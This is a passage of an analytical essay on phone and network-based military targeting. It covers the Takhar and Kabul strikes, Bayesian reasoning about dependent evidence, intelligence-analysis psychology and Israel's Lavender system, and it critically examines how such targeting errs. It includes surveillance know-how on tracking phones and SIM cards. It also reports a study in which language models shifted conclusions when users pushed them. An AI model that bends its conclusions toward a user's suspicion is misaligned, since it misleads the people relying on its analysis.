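Suppose the commander and the mediator in the hypothetical village meet only in person, so the agency has no record of their contact. The mediator's betweenness falls from 17 to 1 and the commander's from 27.5 to 6.5, while the shopkeeper's falls only to 15.5. Without that one edge, the shopkeeper ranks first on both measures.

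Scores from larger networks are usually less sensitive to missing or incorrect data. Researchers test this by taking a network they regard as complete, deleting or altering part of it, recalculating the scores and comparing them with the originals. *Students' network integration as a predictor of persistence in introductory physics courses* (2016) cites results for networks of 40 to 75 people, in which up to 35 per cent of the data could be missing at random without affecting the overall structure for degree, and about 20 per cent for betweenness. According to *Sampling from Social Networks with Attributes* (2017), Smith and Moody tested 12 networks of fewer than 1,000 nodes and found that randomly missing nodes generally had less effect on the larger and more centralised ones.

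*The impact of partially missing communities on the reliability of centrality measures* (2017) cites ten studies for the finding that missing nodes often severely compromise centrality measures. It also describes an experiment in which a node's chance of being missing depended on its centrality. The scores were less reliable when the more central nodes were missing, which is the more realistic case for an armed group because its leaders have the most reason to avoid using phones.

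In the paper's own experiments, however, the measures stayed more accurate when the missing nodes tended to belong to the same community than when they were scattered at random. Betweenness was an exception in networks where a few nodes have very many connections. An agency with no data on one clan may therefore still rank everyone else fairly well, but it will have no scores for the clan's members.

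Network data can contain false links as well as missing ones, and *Robustness of Network Measures to Link Errors* (Platig, Ott and Girvan, 2013) models both. *Sampling from Social Networks with Attributes* also summarises a study by Wang and colleagues, which simulated six errors in two large online networks and a random graph: missing nodes, spurious nodes, missing edges, spurious edges, one node wrongly split into two, and two nodes wrongly merged into one. The errors distorted centrality less than more local measures, such as how many of a person's contacts know one another.

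All of these experiments test whether the damaged network gives roughly the same ranking as the complete one, not whether the people at the top belong to an armed group. In the village, the shopkeeper ranked above the deputy even in the complete network. The experiments also measure error across a whole network. If analysts wrongly merge two nodes out of 10,000, the overall ranking will hardly change, but one of the two people may be killed for something the other did.

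### The Takhar strike

*The Takhar attack* (Clark, 2011) reports that US special forces killed a man in northern Afghanistan on 2 September 2010 because of such a merger. Kate Clark investigated the strike for the Afghanistan Analysts Network, a research organisation in Kabul. She interviewed survivors, witnesses, police, senior Afghan officials and senior officers of the unit that carried it out.

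emptywheel's *Killing Democracy with Bad Intelligence*, a blog post that quotes her report at length, sets out how the intelligence developed. Information from a detainee in US custody allowed the unit to identify one of his relatives, Muhammad Amin, as the Taliban's shadow deputy governor of Takhar province. By monitoring mobile phones, analysts then mapped a cluster of people linked to the Taliban and to the Islamic Movement of Uzbekistan, another militant group. One of the numbers Amin had been calling was in Kabul. The analysts came to believe that somebody had passed its SIM card to Amin, and that he was now using the phone and calling himself Zabet Amanullah.

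Zabet Amanullah was a real person who had fought the Soviet occupation and later been a Taliban commander, but had laid down his arms in 2001. He then worked for a time in human rights, and in Kabul he studied English and computing and part-owned a pharmacy. He still kept in touch with some of the Taliban, so the calls connecting him to Amin may well have been genuine.

In 2010 Amanullah went north to Takhar to help his nephew, Abdul Wahid Khorasani, run for parliament. US forces had by then been tracking the shadow deputy governor for months, and they now took Amanullah for him. On the morning of 2 September, as six vehicles came down through a gorge, an F-16 dropped two bombs and a helicopter gunship followed, according to the Californian broadcaster KPBS (2011), summarising a Frontline documentary. By Clark's count, Amanullah and nine fellow campaigners died. Khorasani was injured but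 survived.

Accounts of the attack differ. KPBS reports eight deaths. The Long War Journal's *‘Taliban military commissioner’ captured in Afghan north* (2010) recounts Khorasani's claims that the aircraft had targeted all six vehicles and that campaign posters clearly marked them. ISAF, NATO's force in Afghanistan, said that only one vehicle was hit and that its video showed no campaign material on the outside. Clark agrees that the military took care to strike only Amanullah's car and chose a place without bystanders.

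### What people who knew him could have said

The analysts never looked into Amanullah's biography. Clark told NPR's *Afghan Raids Common, But What If Target Is Wrong?* (2011) that any local official in Takhar could have confirmed that Amanullah and Amin were two different men. The governor told NPR that Amanullah was not an insurgent. The Independent's *Intelligence failures 'led to deaths of Afghan civilians'* adds that watching the election coverage on national television would have been enough. Clark had met Amanullah in 2008 and thought it implausible that someone living so openly was also a battlefield commander. Stamps in his passport placed him in India, where he was having medical treatment, when the analysts believed their target was running operations in northern Afghanistan.

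The phone records may also have contained evidence that Amin and Amanullah were different people. Amin later said that the two had spoken by phone about two days before the strike, and that Amanullah had explained why he was supporting Khorasani. If Amin remembered correctly, the two men the analysts had treated as one person were talking to each other while the unit was tracking the phone. The call records are not public, so Amin's account is the only evidence for this conversation.

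The unit had some reason to distrust local sources. Many people in Takhar suspected that Qazi Kabir, a rival of Amanullah's, had given the Americans false information. Kabir denied it, and the officers told Clark that they had never heard of him and had learned to be wary of false tip-offs. Such wariness is sensible when an informant accuses his neighbour, but it is a poor reason not to find out who a parliamentary candidate's uncle is. An analyst could have checked that from several public sources without trusting any one of them.

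### How the military defended the identification

ISAF examined the strike with the Afghan interior and defence ministries. ISAF Joint Command's *Assessment of civilian casualties in Takhar complete* (2010), published ten days afterwards, reported that the intended target had been in the vehicle but that the team could not rule out civilian casualties. Luigi Scollo, the Italian general who led the team, called the information behind the strike "extremely accurate". An Afghan intelligence official also told The Long War Journal (2010) that Amin was dead.

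After Clark's report, a NATO spokesman, Lieutenant Colonel John Dorrian, said that several forms of intelligence confirmed the identification after nearly six months of tracking. *Murky Identities and Ties Hinder NATO’s Hunt for Afghan Insurgents, Report Says* (2011) reports that he mentioned confirmation from a family member. The military told NPR that it had iron-clad proof but could not release it without exposing its methods.

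The officers Clark interviewed insisted that the technical evidence was irrefutable. When she pressed them about the existence of a real Zabet Amanullah, they replied that they had been "targeting the telephones", not tracking a name. This was probably accurate, and it explains how the mistake lasted so long. Each week, the unit learned more about where the phone went, and Scollo's information may have been "extremely accurate" about the location of a SIM card. But the tracking did not test the assumption that had connected the phone to Amin.

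The strongest evidence against the military's account is that Michael Semple, a Harvard specialist on the Taliban, interviewed Amin in Pakistan in early 2011. The man he interviewed had identity papers in the name of Muhammad Amin and, Semple told NPR, matched essentially all the personal details the Americans had. According to a statement quoted in *Pretty Unreal* (Foust, 2011), Clark's organisation had also compared the biography supplied by the special forces with Amin's own account and with what two independent sources said about him. Dorrian replied that Amin could not be alive, because intelligence gathered after the strike had confirmed his death.

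Clark's account is much better supported than the military's, although outsiders cannot weigh evidence that they are not allowed to see. For the military to be right, the man in Pakistan would have to be an impostor with the correct name, family and history, and Amanullah's passport, pharmacy and acquaintances would all have to be part of a cover. The unit's link analysis had correctly identified Amin as the shadow deputy governor, as Clark confirmed, and the fatal error was about one SIM card.

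### The other nine

Scollo said the remaining question was why an election official or candidate "was traveling with a known terrorist". If Amanullah was a campaigner, their traveling together needs no explanation. The mistake about him had made his companions look suspicious.

ISAF and the special forces unit still considered the deaths of the nine others legally justified. Clark concluded from their statements that they were using closeness to a target as a proxy for being a combatant. She called on US military lawyers to clarify whether that was enough to remove a civilian's protection.

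The practice does not seem to have been limited to Takhar. In leaked documents about Operation Haymaker, a US campaign in north-eastern Afghanistan, The Intercept found that nearly nine out of ten people killed in airstrikes over five months were not the direct targets. By February 2013 the airstrikes had hit at most 35 of the people the military was looking for, while it had recorded more than 200 people as enemies killed in action. Some of the others were doubtless fighters, since commanders often travel with them. But the source of the documents said the military commonly labelled the dead as enemies until someone proved otherwise, so the records cannot show how many were fighters.

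Clark's *Kill or Capture 2* recounts another odd identification, after a night raid in Takhar in May 2011 killed two men, a woman and a girl. ISAF's spokesman confirmed that the raid had killed its target, a man said to supply weapons, but did not know whether the target was the father of the household or the guest.

### Finding the SIM card

A military can precisely locate a phone it has chosen to track. A cell-site simulator, often called a stingray, imitates a phone tower so that nearby phones connect to it and transmit their identifying numbers. An AI specialist who had worked with defence firms told Bulos that Israeli drones could have used such devices to follow Turmus, even if he had changed SIM cards. Geographical Imaginations, the blog of the geographer Derek Gregory, describes an NSA programme called GILGAMESH, in which sensors on a Predator drone track a phone to within 30 feet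 (about nine metres).

An accuracy of nine metres is enough to pick out a house in a village or a car on an empty road, but not to tell which of four passengers has the phone. A more precise sensor might do that, but it would not have helped Amanullah, who was apparently carrying his own phone.

Armed forces also use phones to estimate where whole populations are. After Israel ordered everyone in northern Gaza to leave in October 2023, its military used mobile phone location data to monitor the evacuation, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). A family whose phone battery has run out may appear in such data to have left.

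### Where the method has worked

Israel's killing of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on 28 February 2026 is probably the most prominent success for this kind of intelligence. Nobody disputes that Israel found him, but almost everything public about the operation comes from anonymous Israeli officials who had reason to advertise their skill.

Phones were only one source of intelligence on Iran's leaders. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel targets Iran’s leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform* (2026) also describes recruited insiders, hacked street cameras and payment systems, and stolen databases of the places where leaders were supposed to shelter in a crisis. A classified AI platform searched the collected data for clues to the leaders' movements. The intelligence services had monitored Khamenei's almost weekly meetings with his closest advisers for much of the previous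 year. When they learned that a meeting planned for the evening of 28 February had moved to the morning, they moved the attack as well.

The bodyguards were a weak point because they carried phones. Iran restricted this in 2025, but an official told the Inquirer that guards would still check their phones as soon as their shifts ended. According to a Financial Times report cited by Lawfare, one hacked camera showed where guards and drivers liked to park inside Khamenei's compound. On the morning of the meeting, Israel used cameras and penetrated mobile networks to confirm that it was going ahead.

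This evidence is much stronger than what the analysts had in Takhar. Everyone knew who Khamenei was and what he did, so the network only had to show where he was. The links in the network also had a known meaning, because a bodyguard's job is to stay close to the person he protects. And the analysts could check the phone data independently against the camera footage.

According to Ynet's *'We knew Tehran like Jerusalem'*, the Financial Times also reported a more ambitious use of the method, in which Israel applied network analysis to billions of data points to find unexpected centres of decision-making and new people to watch or kill. That is much closer to ranking the people in the hypothetical village. It may have worked well, since government staff's reasons for calling one another are easier to guess than a shopkeeper's reasons for making calls. Israel has not published the names the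 analysis produced or how many were unimportant, so there is no way to calculate its precision.

Even with all these sources, an attacker can choose the right building and be wrong about who is inside. In early March, Israel bombed the headquarters in Qom of the Assembly of Experts, the body that chooses the supreme leader, when it expected dozens of members to be meeting there. The strike destroyed the building, but the members had met online and were unharmed. An Israeli defence official told the Inquirer that the aim had been to prevent the meeting, not to kill the members.

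## When do many indications add up to good evidence?

Israel could use camera footage to check its phone data about Khamenei's meeting because cameras and mobile networks tend to fail for different reasons. Agreement from a second reading of the same phones would have added very little, and probability theory provides a way to calculate the difference.

The basic quantity is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an indication is if the person is a target than if not. Suppose 60 per cent of an armed group's members change their SIM card every month, and 3 per cent of other people do. A monthly change then has a likelihood ratio of 20. A man who changes his SIM card every month may still be unlikely to be a member, because the probability that he is one also depends on the prior, the probability of membership before anyone saw the indication. If analysts know nothing else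 about him, the prior is the base rate.

The arithmetic is easiest in odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. By Bayes' theorem:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

With a prior of 1 in 10,000, the odds start at 1 to 9,999. One indication with a likelihood ratio of 20 moves them to 20 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.2 per cent. Three independent indications of that strength have a combined ratio of 8,000, so the odds become 8,000 to 9,999, a probability of about 44 per cent. But if three agencies each read the same phone's records and reported the monthly SIM change, there is only one indication, and the probability is still about 0.2 per cent.

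Suppose that one person in 10,000 is a member and shows all three indications, and that one outsider in 20 shows any given one. The member and about 500 outsiders show the first indication. If the indications are independent, about 25 of those outsiders also show the second, and on average 1.25 show all three. The member is then one of 2.25 people, or 44 per cent. If the three indications are really the same observation, everyone who shows one shows them all, so the member is one of 501 people, or about 0.2 per cent.

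Independence here has a narrow meaning. The indications may well occur together because members do all of these things. The multiplication goes wrong when they also occur together for some other reason, such as driving a lorry. For the second indication, an analyst needs its probability among members who have already shown the first, divided by its probability among outsiders who have already shown the first. For a copied report, both probabilities are 1 and so is the ratio. If half of the outsiders who travel overnight between cities also ring someone on arrival, and half of those keep a second phone for work, the three ratios are 20, 2 and 2. The probability of membership is then 0.8 per cent. (Dependence can also work the other way. Two habits that almost never go together outside the group are worth more as a pair than their separate ratios suggest.)

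### How weak evidence piles up

Intelligence agencies call one form of this problem circular reporting. An informant tells a policeman that a neighbour stores explosives. The policeman tells the army and the intelligence service, and the service passes the story to an ally without naming the informant. The ally includes it in a summary and sends the summary back. An analyst now has the army's report, the service's report and what looks like foreign confirmation, but all three come from one informant, who may have quarrelled with his neighbour.

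Sources can also share an error without copying one another. In Takhar, after analysts attributed a SIM card to the wrong man, they took each of the card's new locations as more information about a Taliban commander.

Other indications are independent but very weak evidence, because innocent people show them almost as often. Ten independent indications, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, have a combined ratio of only about 6, which raises a prior of 1 in 10,000 to 0.06 per cent. Analysts can't tell whether a ratio is 1.2 or 20 without finding out how often innocent people do the same thing. The NSA's analysts at least compared their couriers' phones with random ones, but someone watching a car on a drone's video feed usually has no such comparison.

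During long surveillance, some innocent actions will also look suspicious by chance. If an innocent man does 20 things in a day and each has a 5 per cent chance of looking suspicious, an average of one will look suspicious, and about one such man in 13 will have three or more that do. A folder that records three suspicious actions and leaves out the 17 ordinary ones makes him look much worse than it should.

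Ordinary facts about a man's life matter because they can be evidence of innocence, which has a likelihood ratio below 1 and so lowers the probability of guilt. Suppose three independent indications have raised that probability to 44 per cent, and investigators then find that his employer's delivery schedule explains his travel. If they are ten times more likely to find such a schedule when a man is innocent, the probability falls to about 7 per cent, but analysts who never look for the schedule will still estimate it at 44 per cent.

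### Kabul, 29 August 2021

The US drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul on 29 August 2021 had all of these problems except, as far as anyone has shown, circular reporting. People, not an AI system, drew the inference that led to the strike.

Three days earlier, an attack by ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of the Islamic State, had killed 13 US service members and more than 100 civilians at Kabul airport, where the United States was still evacuating people. In a briefing transcribed by U.S. Central Command (2021), its commander, General Kenneth McKenzie, said that his forces received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats in the 36 hours before the strike. Most came from intercepted signals and some from human sources, and not all of them agreed. One recurring detail was that ISIS-K would use a white Toyota Corolla. Other intelligence pointed to a compound where ISIS-K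 was planning attacks, and as many as six Reaper drones were watching it when a white Corolla pulled up at 8:52 a.m.

The strike cell, the team that ran the operation, followed the car for eight hours. Its driver was Zemari Ahmadi, 43, an electrical engineer who had worked since 2006 for Nutrition and Education International, an aid group based in California. *In U.S. drone strike, evidence suggests no ISIS bomb*, a New York Times investigation reprinted by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, reconstructs his day from security-camera footage and interviews with more than a dozen colleagues and relatives. The two accounts match closely, though some of the matches below are only probable.

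| Time | What the strike cell saw or believed | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 8:52 | The car stops at the suspected ISIS-K compound, and a man there hands over a bag | Probably Ahmadi collecting his boss's laptop from the boss's home |
| 9:05 | The car picks up a man with a bag | A colleague on his way to work |
| 9:35 | Three men enter a building in another compound | The aid group's office |
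| 11:19 | Men unload bags and jugs, at about the time intelligence suggests that an ISIS-K cell leader is dropping off supplies | Probably belongings and empty water containers |
| 12:11 | The car stops outside an office building for over an hour | Probably the visit to a police station where staff asked the Taliban for permission to distribute food |
| 2:00 to 3:47 | Men load what the cell takes for explosives | Containers of water, filled from a hose at the office, and two laptops |
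| 4:11 to 4:39 | The car drops off its passengers one at a time | Colleagues going home |
| 4:51 | The car enters a compound three kilometres from the airport, and a supposed co-conspirator walks up to it | Ahmadi's home, and his cousin Naser greeting him |

Ahmadi was taking water home because deliveries to his neighbourhood had stopped when the government collapsed. Officials also told the Times that they had intercepted messages from the suspected safe house directing the car to make several stops. His passengers said it was a normal working day, which doesn't explain the messages.

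The missile hit at 4:53. It killed Ahmadi and three of his children, Zamir (20), Faisal (16) and Farzad (10). It also killed Naser (30), a former US military contractor, and five small children: Arwin (7), Benyamin (6), Malika (3), Somaya (3) and Hayat (2). Relatives said several of the children had run out to meet the car and were sitting in it as Ahmadi backed into the courtyard.

General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that secondary explosions made it reasonable to conclude that the car had contained explosives. The Times found no collapsed walls or other signs of a second, larger blast. McKenzie later said the most likely cause of the fireball was a propane tank behind the car, though analysts couldn't rule out a small amount of explosive. He called the strike a mistake and said that the car and the people killed were unlikely to have been connected with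 ISIS-K.

### What the sixty reports were about

McKenzie mentioned the 60 reports to explain why his forces had felt reasonably certain. But as he described them, the reports concerned threats to the airport in general. They made an attack by somebody in Kabul more likely, which was a good reason for US forces to close the airport's gates, as they did. They were evidence against Ahmadi only if something connected him to the threat, and at first the only connections were his visit to a compound and his common make of car. If one car in 20 in Kabul was a white Corolla, the match had a likelihood ratio of at most 20, and less if the reports about the Corolla might be wrong.

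Those reports may have been right. The next morning, ISIS-K fired rockets at the airport from the boot of a similar Corolla, near the home of Ahmadi's boss. McKenzie said the rockets came from the suspected compound itself and that the compound was definitely linked to ISIS-K. The boss's family told the Times they had lived in their house for 40 years and had nothing to do with ISIS. Either the drone operators were watching the wrong house in the right neighbourhood, or the two accounts of the 8:52 stop have been wrongly matched.

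After that stop, the car did almost nothing that would distinguish a bomber from a man driving his colleagues to work. McKenzie said the team had interpreted the men's actions as "confirming the intelligence that they were seeing". Such apparent confirmations could add up. Suppose the cell began with a 1 per cent suspicion and treated six later observations as independent, each three times as likely from a bomber as from a commuter. Its suspicion would rise to 88 per cent. If a commuter was in fact just as likely to do all six things, it should have stayed at 1 per cent.

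The cell also seems not to have found out whose office the car had stopped at. McKenzie described the compound as one "which we now know to include" the aid group's office. The car spent more than three and a half of the eight hours there. Knowing that an American aid organisation worked there would have given the cell another explanation for the passengers, the bags and the loading, though it wouldn't have cleared Ahmadi.

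### The inspector general's finding

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, led a further investigation and attributed the strike to "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns", according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, and to read ambiguous evidence as supporting it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan* reports that Said interviewed 29 people, 22 of whom had been directly involved. He found no violation of law and called the strike an honest mistake.

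Said's team also found that video from two minutes before the launch showed a child in the compound. CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike* quotes him as saying that the people watching live "100% did not pick up on the child".

Coffee or Die's *'Evidence of a Child' Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* reports that Said, in the cell's defence, pointed out that he had weeks to review data the cell had to digest in hours. That is a fair defence regarding the child but a less convincing one regarding the car, since McKenzie said that it "was not a rushed strike" and that the cell had cross-checked what it saw against all available intelligence. In the same briefing, he said there had been no time to study the target's pattern of life, meaning his normal routine. Both statements may be true, because the cell had eight hours of Ahmadi's movements but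 did not know what he did on an ordinary Sunday, and it was checking those movements against reports that had made it suspicious in the first place.

Said repeatedly warned against drawing conclusions about the drone programme from a "very unique" strike. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* disagreed, finding that his own account raised profound questions about the programme's methods. The Intercept (2021) called the evidence behind such strikes "often razor thin" and complained that Said had published only a one-page summary of his classified report. The time pressure that day was unusual, but bags, water containers and men getting in and out of cars are common, and other strike cells would have to interpret them too.

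### More information, more confidence

Psychologists studied how people handle accumulating evidence long before drones flew over Kabul. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Heuer (1999) collected articles he had written for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986. In one chapter, which the CIA published separately online as *Do You Really Need More Information?* (1999), he questions the assumption that intelligence fails mainly for lack of information.

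Heuer's main example is an experiment by the psychologist Paul Slovic. Eight experienced horse-race handicappers, who predict races from past performance, looked at a list of 88 variables, such as the weight a horse would carry and the jockey's record. Each chose the five variables he would most want to know, then the best 10, 20 and 40. Slovic gave them data from 40 past races, with the horses' names removed, and they ranked the top five horses in each race using each of the four sets of variables. They also stated how confident they were.

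On average, the handicappers were as accurate with five variables as with 40. With more information, three became less accurate, two improved and three stayed about the same, but all eight became more confident. Their confidence had roughly matched their accuracy with five variables. Slovic described the work in a 1973 talk, *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*. According to a long extract that a blogger called Big Al posted in *Study of Horse Handicappers* (2020), the handicappers also often changed their rankings when they judged the same race twice, and did so more when they had more information.

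In a 1965 experiment, Stuart Oskamp divided a psychological file on a fairly normal man into four periods of his life and gave them one at a time to 32 psychologists. After each part, the psychologists answered the same 25 questions about the man's personality, for which Oskamp knew the answers. Their confidence rose strongly as they read more, but their accuracy hardly improved.

Neither experiment shows that information is useless. Slovic had only eight subjects and was still running the study when he described it. His handicappers had first picked the variables they thought best, so the later ones added less, and many columns on a racing chart presumably overlap. Heuer warned against taking the results at face value, because additional information sometimes improves a judgement, and contradictory information can lower confidence.

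Later work gives firmer support for a gap between confidence and accuracy than for the claim that accuracy stays flat as people get more information. Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2008), in *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence*, ran three studies in which more information raised confidence more than accuracy. One involved experts predicting college football games, according to The Health Care Blog (2011). In a betting experiment in *The illusion of knowledge* (2007), sports fans who knew the teams' names won less money than fans who didn't, but still thought the names helped them.

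By contrast, *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration* reports three studies in which people who gathered more information made better estimates, but the benefit depended on whether the available information predicted the outcome. Meeting that condition is the hard part for a strike cell. More video of Ahmadi's car would not have helped much if nobody knew what to look for in it.

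Heuer thought that most of the raw material analysts receive either adds detail to things they have already considered or makes no real difference to their judgement. It still raises their confidence, because the conclusion seems to rest on more evidence. He also cites an experiment in which stock-market analysts predicted the prices of 50 securities and then explained how they had weighed the evidence. A statistical model built from their predictions was a more accurate account of their method than their own explanations. Experts in such studies tended to rely on a few factors while believing they had used many. An officer who sincerely cites 60 reports may therefore have been persuaded by two or three.

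### Does a structured method help?

Heuer's remedy was analysis of competing hypotheses, or ACH. The analyst lists every plausible explanation across the top of a grid and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each item is consistent with each explanation. Items that fit all the explanations equally well do not help the analyst choose between them. The analyst tries to disprove explanations instead of confirming a favourite, and tentatively prefers the one with the least evidence against it. The analyst then checks how far the conclusion depends on a few items that could be wrong.

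This could have saved Ahmadi only if someone in the cell had thought to put "aid worker driving colleagues" beside "bomber" at the top of the grid. The bags, the passengers and the stops would then have fitted both columns.

Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* (ACH) calls the method a "surprisingly effective, proven process". Later test results have been much less favorable. In *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) compared analysts who had just learned ACH and used it on a probability problem with analysts from the same cohort who had not. The ACH group's probabilities were less coherent and slightly less accurate.

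In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) found that, among 50 randomly assigned analysts, those using ACH were less likely to take account of relevant base rates. The two papers draw on the same experiment, so they shouldn't count as two independent failures of ACH. Martha Whitesmith found in 2019 that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which evidence arrived.

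This is partly because the grid has no place for the prior, the probability of each explanation before the evidence is considered. Dhami and colleagues point out that ACH departs from Bayes' theorem when some explanations start out much likelier than others. The omission matters a great deal when only one person in 10,000 is a member. The grid also lists evidence one line at a time, so three reports from one informant get three lines unless the analyst notices and merges them.

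ACH still leaves a record of what the analyst considered, which helps anyone who reviews the judgement later. It could probably help more if the grid had a row for the base rate and a column for each item's source. Another experiment would be needed to test whether these additions improve accuracy.

### When software merges the reports

If every report carries the number of the original report, the informant's code and the selector behind it, software can group thousands of items by origin in seconds. It can also spot sentences that two reports share, which can suggest a common origin. Agencies often hide informants' identities from each other for good reasons, but they could agree on codes that show when two reports have the same informant without revealing who it is.

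A program that learns from examples can account for some dependence between indications by itself. Given enough records of ordinary people, a random forest can detect that overnight travel and calls on arrival go together among lorry drivers, and give the pair less weight. It can't detect that two reports came from one informant unless the data show it.

It is easiest to lose track of where indications came from when separate programs each produce a score. Suppose that one program rates a man's travel, another his contacts and a third his SIM changes, all using data from the same phone. All three scores will be wrong if the phone belongs to his cousin. If the platform multiplies the scores as though they were independent, it will produce the 44 per cent from the start of this section, when the right answer may be close to 0.2 per cent. An officer who sees only three positive results cannot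 tell that they all came from one phone.

Language models create a newer version of the problem because they paraphrase. Two copies of a report are easy to recognise when their wording is the same, but much harder to recognise once a model has paraphrased each of them. When three reports quote the same informant describing a man as a courier, a model's summary might state that three reports describe him that way, or that one informant, quoted in three reports, does. The model can reliably write the second version only if the text it receives includes the informant's code. If the agency then files the summary as a report, the next search will find four reports that describe the man as a courier.

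Research on language models as analysts mostly doesn't test whether the many indications they combine add up to good evidence. For *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025), researchers asked Microsoft's Copilot what it could do for intelligence work. It suggested finding patterns, writing summaries and merging informants' reports, intercepts and imagery into one picture, but these suggestions don't show whether that picture would be right. *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025), a study of financial analysts' reports, measures the richness of their evidence partly by the sources they use. A longer list of sources is worth having, but a second news story based on the same press release would lengthen it without adding evidence.

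*Before the Action* (2026) is closer to Heuer's concerns. It tests how well 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, generate hypotheses in 988 cases. The models worked either directly or with a library of 12 structured techniques, including ACH, and the paper describes the techniques' effect as conditional. A model might be good at thinking of explanations that nobody in the room has considered, which was badly needed in Kabul. But a benchmark for hypotheses doesn't test whether a model can tell that two reports come from the same source.

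A user's suspicion may also influence a model's conclusions. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested whether 14 leading models changed their conclusions when someone pushed them in a particular direction. The models most likely to be right under neutral conditions were often the most likely to shift under pressure. An analyst who asks "What links this car to the planned attack?" is already pushing the model to find a link. It would be safer to give the same material to a second model or analyst without mentioning the suspicion, and ask what the men in the car are doing.

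## How was Lavender used in Gaza, and what did 90 per cent accuracy mean?

In Gaza, an Israeli intelligence officer spent about 20 seconds on each man whom a program called Lavender had proposed for attack, whereas the strike cell in Kabul had watched one car for eight hours two years earlier. The officer's superiors allowed such short reviews partly because a check had found the program right 90 per cent of the time.

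The account comes from *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. Yuval Abraham interviewed six intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets during the war. They spoke anonymously, and the Israeli military rejects much of what they said.

### A new policy and three programs

In earlier wars, the officers said, the military bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders. Someone had to cross-check the evidence of a man's role, find out where he lived and work out when he was home. After Hamas-led fighters killed around 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023, the military extended the policy to every member of Hamas's armed wing, regardless of rank. A senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said Israel had not routinely tracked junior members and did not know who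 they were.

Lavender supplied the names. It was trained on the files of people Israel already regarded as members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, and identified features they shared. It then searched surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents for those features and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100. In a 2021 book on how to build such a machine, the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence service, gave examples of features: being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months, and changing addresses frequently. The Washington Post found another in its own investigation, published in December 2024, which was being named in Hamas's files.

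Some of these features probably became much less useful once the war began. A new address every few months may be unusual in peacetime, but the bombing displaced almost everyone in Gaza, and one officer said that Palestinians "change phones all the time" in war. If innocent people change addresses or phones as often as fighters do, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the feature can't help distinguish them. Software trained on peacetime data would still treat these changes as evidence that someone was a fighter until it was retrained.

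Gospel, the companion system for buildings, dates from before the war. According to Human Rights Watch, its targets include tunnels and other military sites, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets", civilian structures that the military attacks to shock the population into putting pressure on Hamas. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said analysts used to find 50 new targets a year in Gaza, while the machine generated 100 a day. The Post describes Gospel as an umbrella system that draws on Lavender's scores and many other estimates, while Abraham treats the two as separate. Under either description, a building can be listed because of a judgement about someone who lives there.

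Where's Daddy? tracked the phones of men already on a target list and alerted an officer when one of them entered his family's home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function, but not how the tool works. One officer told Abraham that, when attacks slowed down, he added about 1,200 names to the tracking system "totally of my own accord". An alert could be out of date by the time of a strike. In one case, the software placed a man at home at 8 p.m. and the air force bombed the building at 3 a.m. He had moved to another house with his family, but two other families with children were still inside.

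### A movable threshold

Somebody has to choose the score at which a person is nominated. In a 2023 lecture, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a tool that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold". Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender or one built on the same technology.

B. said that commanders kept shouting for more targets. On days when too few people scored high enough, "we attacked at a lower threshold". The list grew and shrank as the threshold changed, peaking at 37,000 people. When the military defined a Hamas operative more broadly, Lavender began flagging police officers and civil defence workers, who rescue people and fight fires.

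If the scores carry any information, people just below a threshold are less likely to be fighters than people above it, so lowering the threshold makes the list less accurate on average. Suppose one setting produces 15,000 names, 90 per cent of them right, and a lower one adds 22,000 names, 70 per cent of them right. The full list of 37,000 then has 8,100 wrong names, or 22 per cent, although a careful check at the old setting would have found 10 per cent. Lowering the threshold because the day's list was short could also make a man a target when his behaviour had not changed.

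### What the check measured

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They concluded that Lavender was 90 per cent accurate in identifying affiliation with Hamas, and the military then gave officers sweeping approval to adopt its lists. Ynet, relaying the Guardian's account, also attributes this conclusion to the intelligence unit. The military has not released the sample, the threshold applied to it or the evidence the staff used.

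The 90 per cent figure was an estimate of precision, the share of people flagged by Lavender who were fighters, because the staff drew their sample from people it had already selected. "Accuracy" usually means the share of all cases that a classifier gets right. By that measure, a program that flagged nobody in Gaza would be about 98 per cent accurate, because about 98 per cent of Gazans are not fighters even by Israel's count. The figure also cannot have meant that Lavender wrongly flagged 10 per cent of non-fighters, since that would have put some 225,000 of them on the list. The check did not show how many fighters Lavender had missed.

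A precision of 90 per cent on a list of 37,000 implies 3,700 wrong names, but only if the sample that the staff checked represents the list. The number is also uncertain because of chance in sampling. If the staff checked 300 people and found 30 errors, the true error rate could plausibly lie between 7 and 14 per cent, or roughly 2,600 to 5,100 people on the full list. The score threshold for listing someone could affect the error rate much more than chance does. Nobody has reported whether the staff repeated the check when the list reached 37,000.

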